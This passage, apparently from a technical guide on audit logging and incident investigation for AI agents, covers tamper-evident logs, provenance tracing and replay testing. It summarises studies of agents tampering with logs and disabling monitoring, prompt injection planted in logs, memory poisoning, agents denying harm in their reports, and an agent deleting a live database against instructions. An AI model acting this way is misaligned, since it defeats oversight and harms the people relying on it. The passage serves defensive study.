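The November 2025 version of MCP requires servers to validate the inputs to their tools, but only recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A separate feature lets servers send log messages, but AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, reports that the release candidate for the July 2026 version marks it for removal and directs developers to general-purpose monitoring tools. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extended protocol with audit logging built in.

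### What storage costs

Suppose a frame averages 0.5 MB, a session has 50 steps and a company runs 10,000 sessions a day:

0.5 MB × 50 × 10,000 = 250,000 MB = 250 GB a day

Six months of frames would take up about 46 TB, which would cost about $900 a month to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Almost all of that space would hold content, since an entry in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues took only 512 bytes.

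Most of the content is also repetition, because each prompt contains the previous one. Let *a* be the size of the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, *b* the new material added at each step and *T* the number of steps. Storing every frame whole takes

aT + bT(T + 1)/2

while storing each piece once takes

a + bT

With *a* = 0.09 MB, *b* = 0.016 MB and *T* = 50, a session takes 24.9 MB when stored whole but 0.89 MB without the repetition. The company's 250 GB a day falls to about 9 GB.

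In this technique, called deduplication, the harness splits the input into pieces, stores each piece once under its hash, and writes a list of hashes for each frame. This still counts as full frame logging if the pieces can be reassembled into exactly the input that the model received. The harness can check this by rebuilding the frame and comparing its hash with the original's. Deduplication saves less storage for screenshots, because a new image needs its own copy even if only the clock on the screen has changed. Losing one piece damages every frame that used it, so the company needs a backup.

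Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording a version number instead of a copy for documents that rarely change, but they recommend full copies of any memory the agent can write to. A version number works only as long as someone keeps the old versions.

Sampling saves space by discarding whole sessions. If the company keeps one session in ten at random, a single fraudulent payment has a 90% chance of leaving no record. With five independent frauds, the chance that none is in the log is still 59%. A random sample is adequate for estimating how often the detector raises false alarms, but poor for investigating rare events.

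A better compromise is to keep every session for a short period, then delete those that involved no risky action. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. The choice of which sessions to keep shouldn't depend only on the detector's alerts, because the company would then delete the records of attacks that the detector missed.

### Privacy and secrets

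The main objection to full frame logging is that it creates a second copy of everything the agent reads, including private emails, bank details and perhaps passwords. A thief who broke into the log could read the emails without breaking into the mailbox. European data-protection law also requires companies to limit the personal data they keep. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information in its report.

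Encryption reduces the harm from a stolen log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The company can also delete old entries by destroying their keys, which makes the entries unreadable. But the system derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key. Anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch, including events whose own keys were deleted. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the legal duty to erase data.

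Redaction removes sensitive values before anyone stores or shares the record. Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures* recommends logging each tool call and its parameters with sensitive information removed. For the supplier payment, following this advice could delete the account number, which is the main evidence. Storing a plain hash of the number is not much safer than storing the number itself, because a British account number has only eight digits and a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities to find the match.

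Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted version in the incident report and keep the complete log for investigators who need it. This preserves the evidence, but the company must control who can open the complete log and record each time someone does. The company could also require two people to agree before anyone reads an employee's emails.

The model rarely needs to see passwords or access keys, so the harness can add the credential after the model has written its call, and log only which credential it used. The secret then never appears in the model's context or the log, and nobody has to redact it.

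### How long to keep the record

A company can't rely on its model provider to keep the evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A supplier may take more than 30 days to complain about an unpaid invoice, so the provider's copy could be gone before anyone knew there was a problem.

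Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU's AI Act will require AI systems classified as high-risk to keep automatic logs throughout their life, and those logs must be retained for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues report that amendments have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. An assistant that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents, so a log could meet the legal minimum and still leave out most of a frame.

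Six months may also be too short when an attack works through the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves a false account number in January and first uses it in August, the frame that shows where the number came from may already be gone. The company should keep the record of each memory change for as long as the assistant can use the saved information, and for long enough afterwards to investigate any payment that relied on it.

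## Keeping the record trustworthy when the agent or its host is compromised

An attacker who takes over the computer running the office assistant can try to alter the assistant's log, and a misbehaving agent may do the same. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

An attacker who controls the machine could change the recorded amount of the £8,400 payment, delete the entry containing the forged email, or reorder the entries so that a late approval appears to come before the payment. The attacker could also fork the log, keeping two versions and showing one to the auditor and the other to the bank. Cryptography can reveal all of these changes if someone outside the attacker's control holds a small piece of evidence about the original log. It can't reveal an event that never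 reached the log, such as a program's call to the bank that bypassed the harness.

### Storing the log out of reach

The harness should send each entry immediately to a separate machine that allows new entries to be added but not old ones to be changed. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that past entries don't need more elaborate protection when there is a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine. The agent's credentials must not give access to that machine, and ideally a different team administers it.

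Fokou keeps the log in a separate process on the same computer. The agent can't read, change or delete entries, but an attacker who takes over that process can. Abdollahi and colleagues run the agent in one virtual machine and the policy checks and log in another, and the processor keeps the two apart even if an attacker controls the host's operating system. The agent's virtual machine has no network or storage device of its own, so every file or network request passes through the other one, which logs it. In tests on a development board, throughput between the two virtual machines was 51 to 70% lower than over an ordinary connection within one.

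Log entries can also go missing without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether logs stay complete and fast under real load, noting that the literature focuses instead on how to make them immutable. For payments, the harness can wait for a receipt from the log machine before it contacts the bank.

Whoever administers the log machine could still delete entries. According to Schneier and Kelsey, no cryptographic method can prevent this. Only write-once hardware can, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can instead provide tamper evidence, which lets a reader detect later changes to a record but does not necessarily prevent them.

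### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email with new bank details | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Payment of £8,400 | 3fa1 | b27c |
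| 3 | Bank confirms the payment | b27c | 90de |

Suppose an attacker changes the payment to £840. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51e8, but entry 3 still contains b27c. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also breaks the chain.

But the attacker can repair the chain by writing 51e8 into entry 3 and recalculating its hash as well. All three entries then agree, and the only remaining sign of tampering is that the last hash is no longer 90de. Someone beyond the attacker's reach must therefore have kept the original hash. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a chained log for data processing, acknowledges this limit. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out a related one: if an attacker deletes the last entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Its verification program can therefore take as input a last hash and an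 entry count stored elsewhere.

A machine that is often offline can't send out its latest hash after every entry. Schneier and Kelsey's solution is a secret key that changes each time. The logging machine and a trusted machine share a starting key, A₀. The logging machine uses key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for entry *j*, then replaces the key with

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and destroys the old one. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ but can't forge codes for earlier entries. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀, so it will detect changed or missing entries when it next receives the log.

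### Merkle trees and outside publication

An auditor who wants to check one payment shouldn't need to read a thousand other entries. With a Merkle tree, the company can prove that an entry belongs to a batch without showing the rest. Suppose a batch has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The recorder combines them in pairs:

p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d), M = H(p ‖ q)

*M* is the root of the tree. To prove that the third entry belongs to the batch, the company gives the auditor that entry along with *d* and *p*. The auditor computes *c* from the entry, then *q* and *M*, and compares *M* with a root obtained earlier. The auditor sees a hash of the fourth entry but not its content. For a batch of 100 entries, the proof needs only seven hashes.

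The Agent Flight Recorder, the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, makes one tree per batch and links the roots:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

*Mₜ* is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and *Rₜ₋₁* is the linked root of the previous batch. If an attacker deletes a whole batch, the next batch's linked root is no longer consistent with the one before it.

The recorder then publishes each 32-byte *Rₜ* on a public blockchain. No log content leaves the company. Publication also exposes forks, because two versions of a batch have different roots and only one can match the published value.

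An attacker can still tamper with entries written since the last publication. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that publication required on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 events at one event a second. Publishing in batches of 100 would leave entries exposed for up to 100 seconds and cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of 10 would reduce the exposure to 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. An office assistant that logs twenty events an hour would take five hours to fill a batch of 100, so it should publish at fixed times instead. Someone also has to check that the roots keep appearing, because a dishonest operator could delay them.

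### Measurements of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five configurations, each adding one part to the previous one. They simulated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls and repeated the speed tests 30 times. To test detection, they tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions for each kind of attack.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
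|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log (JSON) | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With publication | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers say the full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event in total, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The delay is negligible beside a call to a bank. The slowest 1% of events take about 30 milliseconds because they close a batch and prepare its publication, which a production system could do in the background. The researchers also replayed five runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, and found that the full system added about 14 microseconds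 per event.

None of the configurations raised a false alarm, but the hash chain missed changes to the last entry, which no later entry covers. It detected the other changes only because the simulated attacker did not recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who did, as in the £840 example, would escape detection in every configuration except the one that publishes its roots.

The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and measured how precisely an investigator could find them. A text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, a precision of 0.013. A text search for delegated actions had a precision of 0.077. Searching the structured fields returned only relevant entries both times. The configuration without a hash chain did equally well, so the improvement comes from the fields and not the cryptography. The comparison favours structured fields,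 because the researchers chose the queries and many companies already use something better than text search.

### Whom the reader has to trust

A blockchain is only one way to keep evidence out of an attacker's hands.

| Method | What it does | Whom or what the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevents changes to stored entries | Whoever runs the storage |
| Signed digest | The company signs its latest hash and sends it out | The holder of the signing key |
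| Transparency log | An outside operator adds the hash to a public append-only list | The log's operator |
| Timestamping service | An outside service signs the hash and the time | The service |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the hash | The network's continued operation |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is more useful when the parties have never agreed on an intermediary, for example when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and the companies later dispute who authorised an action. The researchers did not test their own system against the alternatives. For the office assistant, sending the latest root to the company's outside auditor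 every few minutes would probably be enough.

Of these methods, only storage preserves the log itself. If the company loses the entries, a published root can prove that the log existed but can't restore them.

Few agent systems have any of this protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches and found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two. One product, Enclawed, keeps a hash-chained log of every decision to admit or refuse a tool server. Its developer, Metere (2026), describes it in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*.

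### An unchanged log can still be false or incomplete

A valid hash chain shows that the recorded entries are unchanged, but not that they were true or that the harness recorded everything. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made aider write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

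Ordinary software can also leave gaps in the record. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, Dai and colleagues found replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal an action missing from the log. Suppose the assistant made three approved payments and logged them all. If it also made a fourth, unapproved payment and didn't log it, the log would be identical, with the same hashes and signatures. No check that uses only this log can tell the two cases apart.

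Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions from the record. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, separate recorders number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or changes to memory, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. This method misses actions outside those channels because they never receive a number.

Entries written after a compromise are also untrustworthy. As Schneier and Kelsey explain, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants, and the chain will preserve false entries as reliably as true ones. If an attacker took over at 14:00 and the last publication was at 13:58, investigators can verify the entries up to 13:58. The attacker may have rewritten the entries between 13:58 and 14:00 and invented everything after 14:00.

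### Comparing independent logs

A second log, written by a party the attacker doesn't control, can reveal what the first one leaves out. It could be the bank's records, the operating system's records or a network log. A network log may show a connection to an unfamiliar server with no corresponding tool call, although encryption usually hides what the agent sent.

Investigators should check the assistant's log and the bank's records for payments that appear in only one of them. A payment that appears only in the bank's records points to an omission from the log or to someone else using the login. A payment that appears only in the log may have failed, or the entry may be false.

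A mismatch doesn't always show who acted. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed and chained log contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The company could resolve this by giving the agent its own login and having the gateway record which program sent each message.

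Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons on coding agents. Working from outside the harness, they logged all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed, then compared this second log with the harness's record. On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. They had no false alarms on the unaltered records, but found that SWE-agent itself had dropped replies from 15 of them. Reading a record without a second log was much less effective. In an earlier set of runs, the most discriminating of three language models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three volunteers flagged 37% and 10%.

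The rules need exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds. In another test, the researchers' predefined exceptions were too narrow, and 37 of 115 unaltered records raised alarms. Attackers can also exploit the rules. A language model that knew them added 35 false entries by repeating genuine sentences from the same record, and all 35 passed. The researchers then allowed each genuine sentence to account for only one entry, and the model's next 50 attempts failed.

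One log outside the harness may not be enough. Dai and colleagues also built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false pass. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

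The second log also needs a different administrator, since anyone who controls both logs can alter them to match. For model traffic, the provider's own copies can be used to check the company's log until the provider deletes them. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies, and all of them matched their log exactly.

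## Reconstructing an incident from the record

When the real supplier complains that nobody has paid its invoice, the company has to work out what happened. An investigation has six steps:

1. Preserve the record.
2. Identify the harmful action.
3. Trace backwards to the inputs that could have supplied its arguments.
4. Trace forwards to everything else those inputs affected.
5. Test the suspected cause.
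6. Change the layer that failed.

### Preserving the record

The investigator first copies the assistant's frames, the bank's records, the original email and every version of the approved account list, then checks the log against a hash stored elsewhere. Ordinary work would otherwise destroy evidence, because finance will correct the list, the model's provider will delete its copies, and the assistant may overwrite its own memory. Meanwhile, the company can suspend the assistant's payments and ask the bank to recall the money, since neither step alters the log.

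The harmful action is the call that caused the loss, in this case the request to pay £8,400 to the new account. The investigator should check the bank's records to confirm that the payment was made, because the log may contain a proposed call that the harness never ran.

### Tracing backwards and forwards

Samuel King and Peter Chen introduced backward tracing for computer break-ins in 2003, with a tool called BackTracker. King, Mao and colleagues explain in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* that the tool logs events in which one object on a computer affects another, such as a program writing a file. An investigator starts from a suspicious file or program, and BackTracker finds each earlier event that could have affected it, then the events that could have affected those, and so on. Timing rules out many candidates, since a program that read a file at 10:00 can't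 have used a change made to it at 10:05.

King and colleagues added forward tracing, which uses the same log to find what a suspicious object affected later, and extended both searches across several computers. They released a worm on a test network of four web servers, whose activity came to 1.6 million events. From an alert on one server, they traced the worm back to the server where it had entered the network, then forward to the other two it had infected.

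This method's weakness is that it finds every event that could have mattered, even those that did not. On Linux, each login reads and writes a shared file, so every new login appears to depend on all earlier ones. King and colleagues filter out such events but acknowledge that a filter can hide an important step. *SLEUTH* (2018) reports that a backward search typically reaches many possible entry points, although a targeted attack often has only one. It therefore gives each step a weight, which is low where untrusted data enters a trusted program and high where the data was already trusted, and prefers the entry point whose path has the lowest total weight.

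This problem is worse with agents because each prompt includes the previous one, so every earlier input could have affected every later call. Tracing each argument of the harmful call separately narrows the search.

### The supplier payment in six frames

The following log is invented and covers two sessions, on a Monday and a Thursday. The real account number ends in 2093 and the forged one in 4471.

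| Frame | New material in the model's input | Model's output | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday 14:03:07 | Request to pay whatever is due | Read the latest supplier email | Tool allowed |
| 2, Monday 14:03:09 | Email giving a new account, 4471 | Find the open invoice | Detector score 0.42, threshold 0.80 |
| 3, Monday 14:03:12 | Invoice for £8,400; account on record, 2093 | Pay £8,400 to 4471 | Account on approved list; employee confirms |
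| 4, Monday 14:03:15 | Bank's confirmation | Save a note that the supplier uses 4471 | None |
| 5, Thursday 10:20:02 | Request to pay a second invoice, for £2,150; saved note | Pay £2,150 to 4471 | Account on approved list; employee confirms |
| 6, Thursday 10:20:05 | Bank's confirmation | Tell the employee that the invoice is paid | None |

The investigator starts from the payment call in frame 3. Its invoice number and amount match the invoice database. The account number is in neither the employee's request nor the invoice. It first appears in the email in frame 2. Frame 3's input also contains it, but only because that prompt repeats the earlier prompt. The search should also cover other forms of the number, such as one with spaces or one inside an image, because an exact text match would miss them.

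The next records come from outside the agent's log. The mail server received the email at 09:12, and someone in finance added the account to the company's approved list at 09:40, more than four hours before the assistant read the email. The assistant never read the list, so it can't have got the account number there, but the list explains why the check passed.

Three safeguards let the payment through. The detector gave the email a score well below its threshold. The account check worked as written, but the list it used was wrong. An employee confirmed the payment, but the stored confirmation message, "Pay Supplier Ltd £8,400?", didn't mention that the account had changed. The same email had misled both the assistant and the finance department, so the account check was not independent of the assistant's mistake.

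To trace forwards, the investigator searches every later frame for the forged account. The assistant saved it to memory in frame 4 and used it for a second payment in frame 5, which brings the loss to £10,550. Thursday's session doesn't contain the email, so someone who examined only that session would trace the number to the company's own notes and might conclude that it was genuine. The investigator should also search the logs of any other assistant that received the email, and the bank's records, because an employee could have paid the account by hand.

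### Agent runs as graphs

Software can do much of this searching if it stores the run as a graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts a log, which lists events in order, with an execution graph. The graph's nodes are items such as tool calls, outputs and memory entries. Its edges show which items influenced which others, and the difficult part is deciding when to draw one.

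*Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws edges for individual arguments. Each edge runs from the call that returned a value to the call that used it, and is labelled with the argument's name. In the supplier case, an edge labelled "account" would run from the email to the payment, and one labelled "amount" from the invoice search to the payment. If a value has no identifiable source, the system treats it as hostile.

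*Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. If *S* is the set of calls that supplied an argument, then

depth(S) = max d(c) over all calls c in S

where *d(c)* is 0 if call *c* used a trusted tool, and otherwise 1 plus the greatest depth among *c*'s own arguments. The account number in frame 3 has a depth of 1, because it came from an email. In frame 5 it came from memory. If the company counts memory as a trusted tool, the depth is 0 and the forged number looks safe.

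Connecting the memory entry to its origin avoids this error. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) links each write to a stored item with later reads of the same item. The log contains both the write and the reads, so the software can look up these links instead of inferring them. Such a link would connect frame 5 to frame 4, from which an investigator can trace the entry to the email.

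Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the whole search as rules in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. Their graph separates lasting components, such as tools and long-term memory, from the events of one run. Each rule specifies a starting point, a path to trace backwards, a path to trace forwards and the conditions that count as a violation. One rule, for misuse of a legitimate tool, starts at the tool, traces back to untrusted content that influenced the call and traces forward to effects beyond the user's task. Li and colleagues report that the method reconstructed attacks in four scenarios, including one in which false information stayed in memory between sessions. They assume that nobody can tamper with the software that collects the evidence.

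### Incidents that begin in memory

An attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's memory long before it does any harm. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) found that whether a log of tool calls reveals such attacks depends on how the agent reads its memory. When the agent had to call a tool to get the planted information, the log showed that call before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks that Leong examined.

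Some frameworks instead insert relevant memories into the prompt automatically, so there is no tool call to log. In a comparison using GPT-4.1, the sequence of a memory read followed by a harmful message appeared in all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool and in none of the 141 that used automatic insertion. Leong considers this comparison provisional because the attacks came from only nine or ten distinct set-ups.

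A full frame contains the inserted text, so an investigator can see what the model received. The record also needs the memory entry's identifier, so that the investigator can trace when the agent saved the entry and from what source. Leong points out that standard monitoring formats can already log automatic memory reads as separate events.

The same sequence makes a poor alarm, because an agent also reads its memory before sending harmless messages. It appeared in 24.7 to 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests on 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of alerts would come from an attack. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter. The sequence is more useful after an incident, when investigators know which memory entry is false and need a list of the sessions that read it.

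### What a matching account number proves

An investigator might make three claims about the forged email: that it contained the account number before the payment, that the assistant cited it as the source, and that it caused the payment. Each claim needs different evidence. A text search can establish the first. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) acknowledges that its own graph records the reuse of text and not causation, so a graph of that kind would not establish the third.

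To establish which item an agent cited, an investigator needs a record of the citation and a way to identify the item it refers to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with 64 cases from simulated banking tasks. In one case, an agent read a bill and then paid the account named in it. The agent gave its source as "in-3", and a separate table showed that this meant the bill.

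Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the account number, *B* the labels the agent cited, and *m* the table that translates labels into records. The citations that the evidence supports are

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

meaning the records that both contain the number and correspond to a cited label. Without the table, a reader can guess that "in-3" is the bill, but can't establish it.

Yun and colleagues gave the logs to two language models, sometimes without the table. In 28 cases the question couldn't be answered without the table, so the correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of these answers matched the full record. A test that checked only whether answers were right would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. GPT-5.6-luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of which matched the full record.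 In 11 cases both models made the same correct guess, so agreement between two AI analysts doesn't show that the evidence supports a finding.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 21. Across all 64 cases, each model still made 15 mistakes. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made none, with or without the table. Companies should therefore use ordinary code for these checks and keep the table with the log. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one. They also didn't test human investigators.

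### Why the agent's own account is not proof

Even a properly recorded citation shows only what the agent wrote about its source, and the agent's description of its actions has the same limit. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI and compared the agents' final messages with what had happened. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and those using GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

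An agent's writing before it acts can be just as uninformative. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had read a tool output that revealed the danger, but its own text didn't identify the danger in any of those 64. Another language model produced these counts by reviewing the transcripts, so they may contain errors.

Asking the assistant on Friday why it made Monday's payment doesn't help either. The model bases its explanation on whatever text the harness gives it, so the explanation is another interpretation of the log rather than a first-hand account.

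### When an AI analyst reads the log

Companies may still want a language model to search thousands of frames. *Minos* (2026), for example, divides backward tracing among several cooperating agents. But a complete log includes the attacker's text, which can also mislead the model searching it.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud-computing logs and gave the logs to debugging agents built on eight models. One log entry reported an error and recommended a command, supposedly from the company's procedures, that would have given a program much wider permissions. When the prompt allowed the agents to fix problems, they ran the planted command word for word in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. The test software intercepted the commands, so they did no damage.

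When Shah told the agents only to report their findings, the rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. Detectors examining the logs caught at most one of the 32 attacks, although they recognised the same instructions outside a log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 115 of 160 trials but still ran other dangerous commands in 31. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent analysing logs could cause an accident even without an attacker.

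Shah recommends giving such agents read-only tools and requiring a person to confirm any change. Read-only access keeps an AI analyst from damaging systems, but a planted sentence could still lead it to conclude that finance had verified the new account. *LogJack* measured only commands, so it doesn't show how often an agent would reach a false conclusion like this. The analyst should cite a frame number for each finding so that a program or a person can check it.

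### Testing the suspected cause

The trace shows that the email supplied the account number, but not why the assistant used it instead of the one on the invoice. If the email also contained the sentence "Your finance team has already approved this change," the investigator can test whether it influenced that choice by sending frame 3's stored input to the same model 20 times, then another 20 times with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place.

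If the model pays the forged account in 16 of the original runs and 5 of the edited ones, the sentence almost certainly makes the payment more likely, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. But the result can't show that Monday's payment depended on the sentence, since the model sometimes paid without it.

The account check is ordinary code, so the investigator can rerun it and get a definite answer. With the list as it stood before 09:40, the check rejects the payment. The change to the list was therefore necessary for the payment to get through.

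A model's choices vary between runs, so replaying a decision gives an estimate of how often the model makes each choice, and a few runs can be misleading. In one of the incidents Wang and colleagues rebuilt, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions and later in 12 of 30. Even if 15 runs cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%.

The outside world also changes. The attacker may have taken down a web page, or the provider may have retired the model. The harness should therefore answer tool calls from the log and never from the live bank. This works until the model makes a call that isn't in the log. From then on, the investigator has to simulate the responses.

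### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

ROGUE-AI applies the same kind of test to incidents whose logs are private. Wang and colleagues worked from public reports, so they couldn't replay the original sessions. Instead, they had AI agents build an offline copy of each reported situation and a matched control, a second copy that lacked only the suspected hazard. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

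τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

The main example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database at SaaStr during a freeze on code changes. The user had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. The report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing one database.

In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demonstration program. The program's automated tests begin by recreating a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five current models erased the records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation. The models differed greatly, however, and GPT-5.6-luna did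 not erase the records in any of 60 additional sessions.

Several precautions make the comparisons more reliable. Before testing any model, the researchers ran a scripted reckless agent, which had to cause harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control. A model from a different company reviewed each copy. The researchers used ordinary code to assess harm from the final state of the files or database.

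The researchers made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. They reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, counting any replication in which a model caused harm in even one session. The main tests reproduced only 57 of the 108. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 worked only after the researchers gave agents more time or corrected details. The evidence for the suspected cause was statistically significant in 32 replications.

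Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue behind these tests that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection. Among the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 88 involved an adversary. Security research has therefore concentrated on attacks, although accidents cause most of the reported harm. However, public reports are a biased sample, and a company may notice a deleted database sooner than a quiet theft.

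In the replications, the agents also caused harm more often when there was no attacker than when outside text contained planted instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 26% and 0%. Malicious tools and add-ons led to harm more often than either, in 49 to 73% of sessions. The agent had installed them at the user's request and followed their instructions.

### Which defences and warnings worked

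Wang and colleagues tested defences taken from the original reports or from the vendors' repairs. They then altered some attacks and hazards to get around each defence. The table shows the total number of harmful sessions across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | After changes to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels in the prompt | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
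| Limits on tools, credentials or spending | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The limits were weakest when they checked the form of an action rather than its effect. One defence searched outgoing messages for account balances but didn't open attachments, so the agent could send the balances in a spreadsheet. A more exact check can be very effective. A changed tool caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended only on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when approval depended on a hash of the tool's description.

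Confirmation probably worked better here than it would in a company, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required and never tired of reading requests. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without a defence, although the other models finished a larger share with confirmation than without a defence.

The researchers also tested warnings on cases where the models had usually caused harm. Without a warning, the five models caused harm in 85 to 98% of sessions. When a note after each tool output stated both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. A note that stated only the hazard left the rate at 58 to 82%, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67 to 80%. A neutral note of the same length had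 almost no effect.

Someone has to know about the hazard before they can write a warning of this kind, so it is more useful for preventing a repeat than a first accident. It also doesn't help every model. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to the first harmful step and changed one element at a time. In 53 sessions, the agent hadn't seen the hazard, and a warning at least halved the rate of harm. In 42 others, the agent went ahead even with the hazard stated in the latest tool output.

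These results come from simulations, mostly with a single harness, so they don't give the rate of harm for any particular product. Reports also leave out much of what a log would contain. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports didn't describe what led the agent to the harmful step. Failing to reproduce an incident therefore doesn't show that its report is false.

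### Changing the layer that failed

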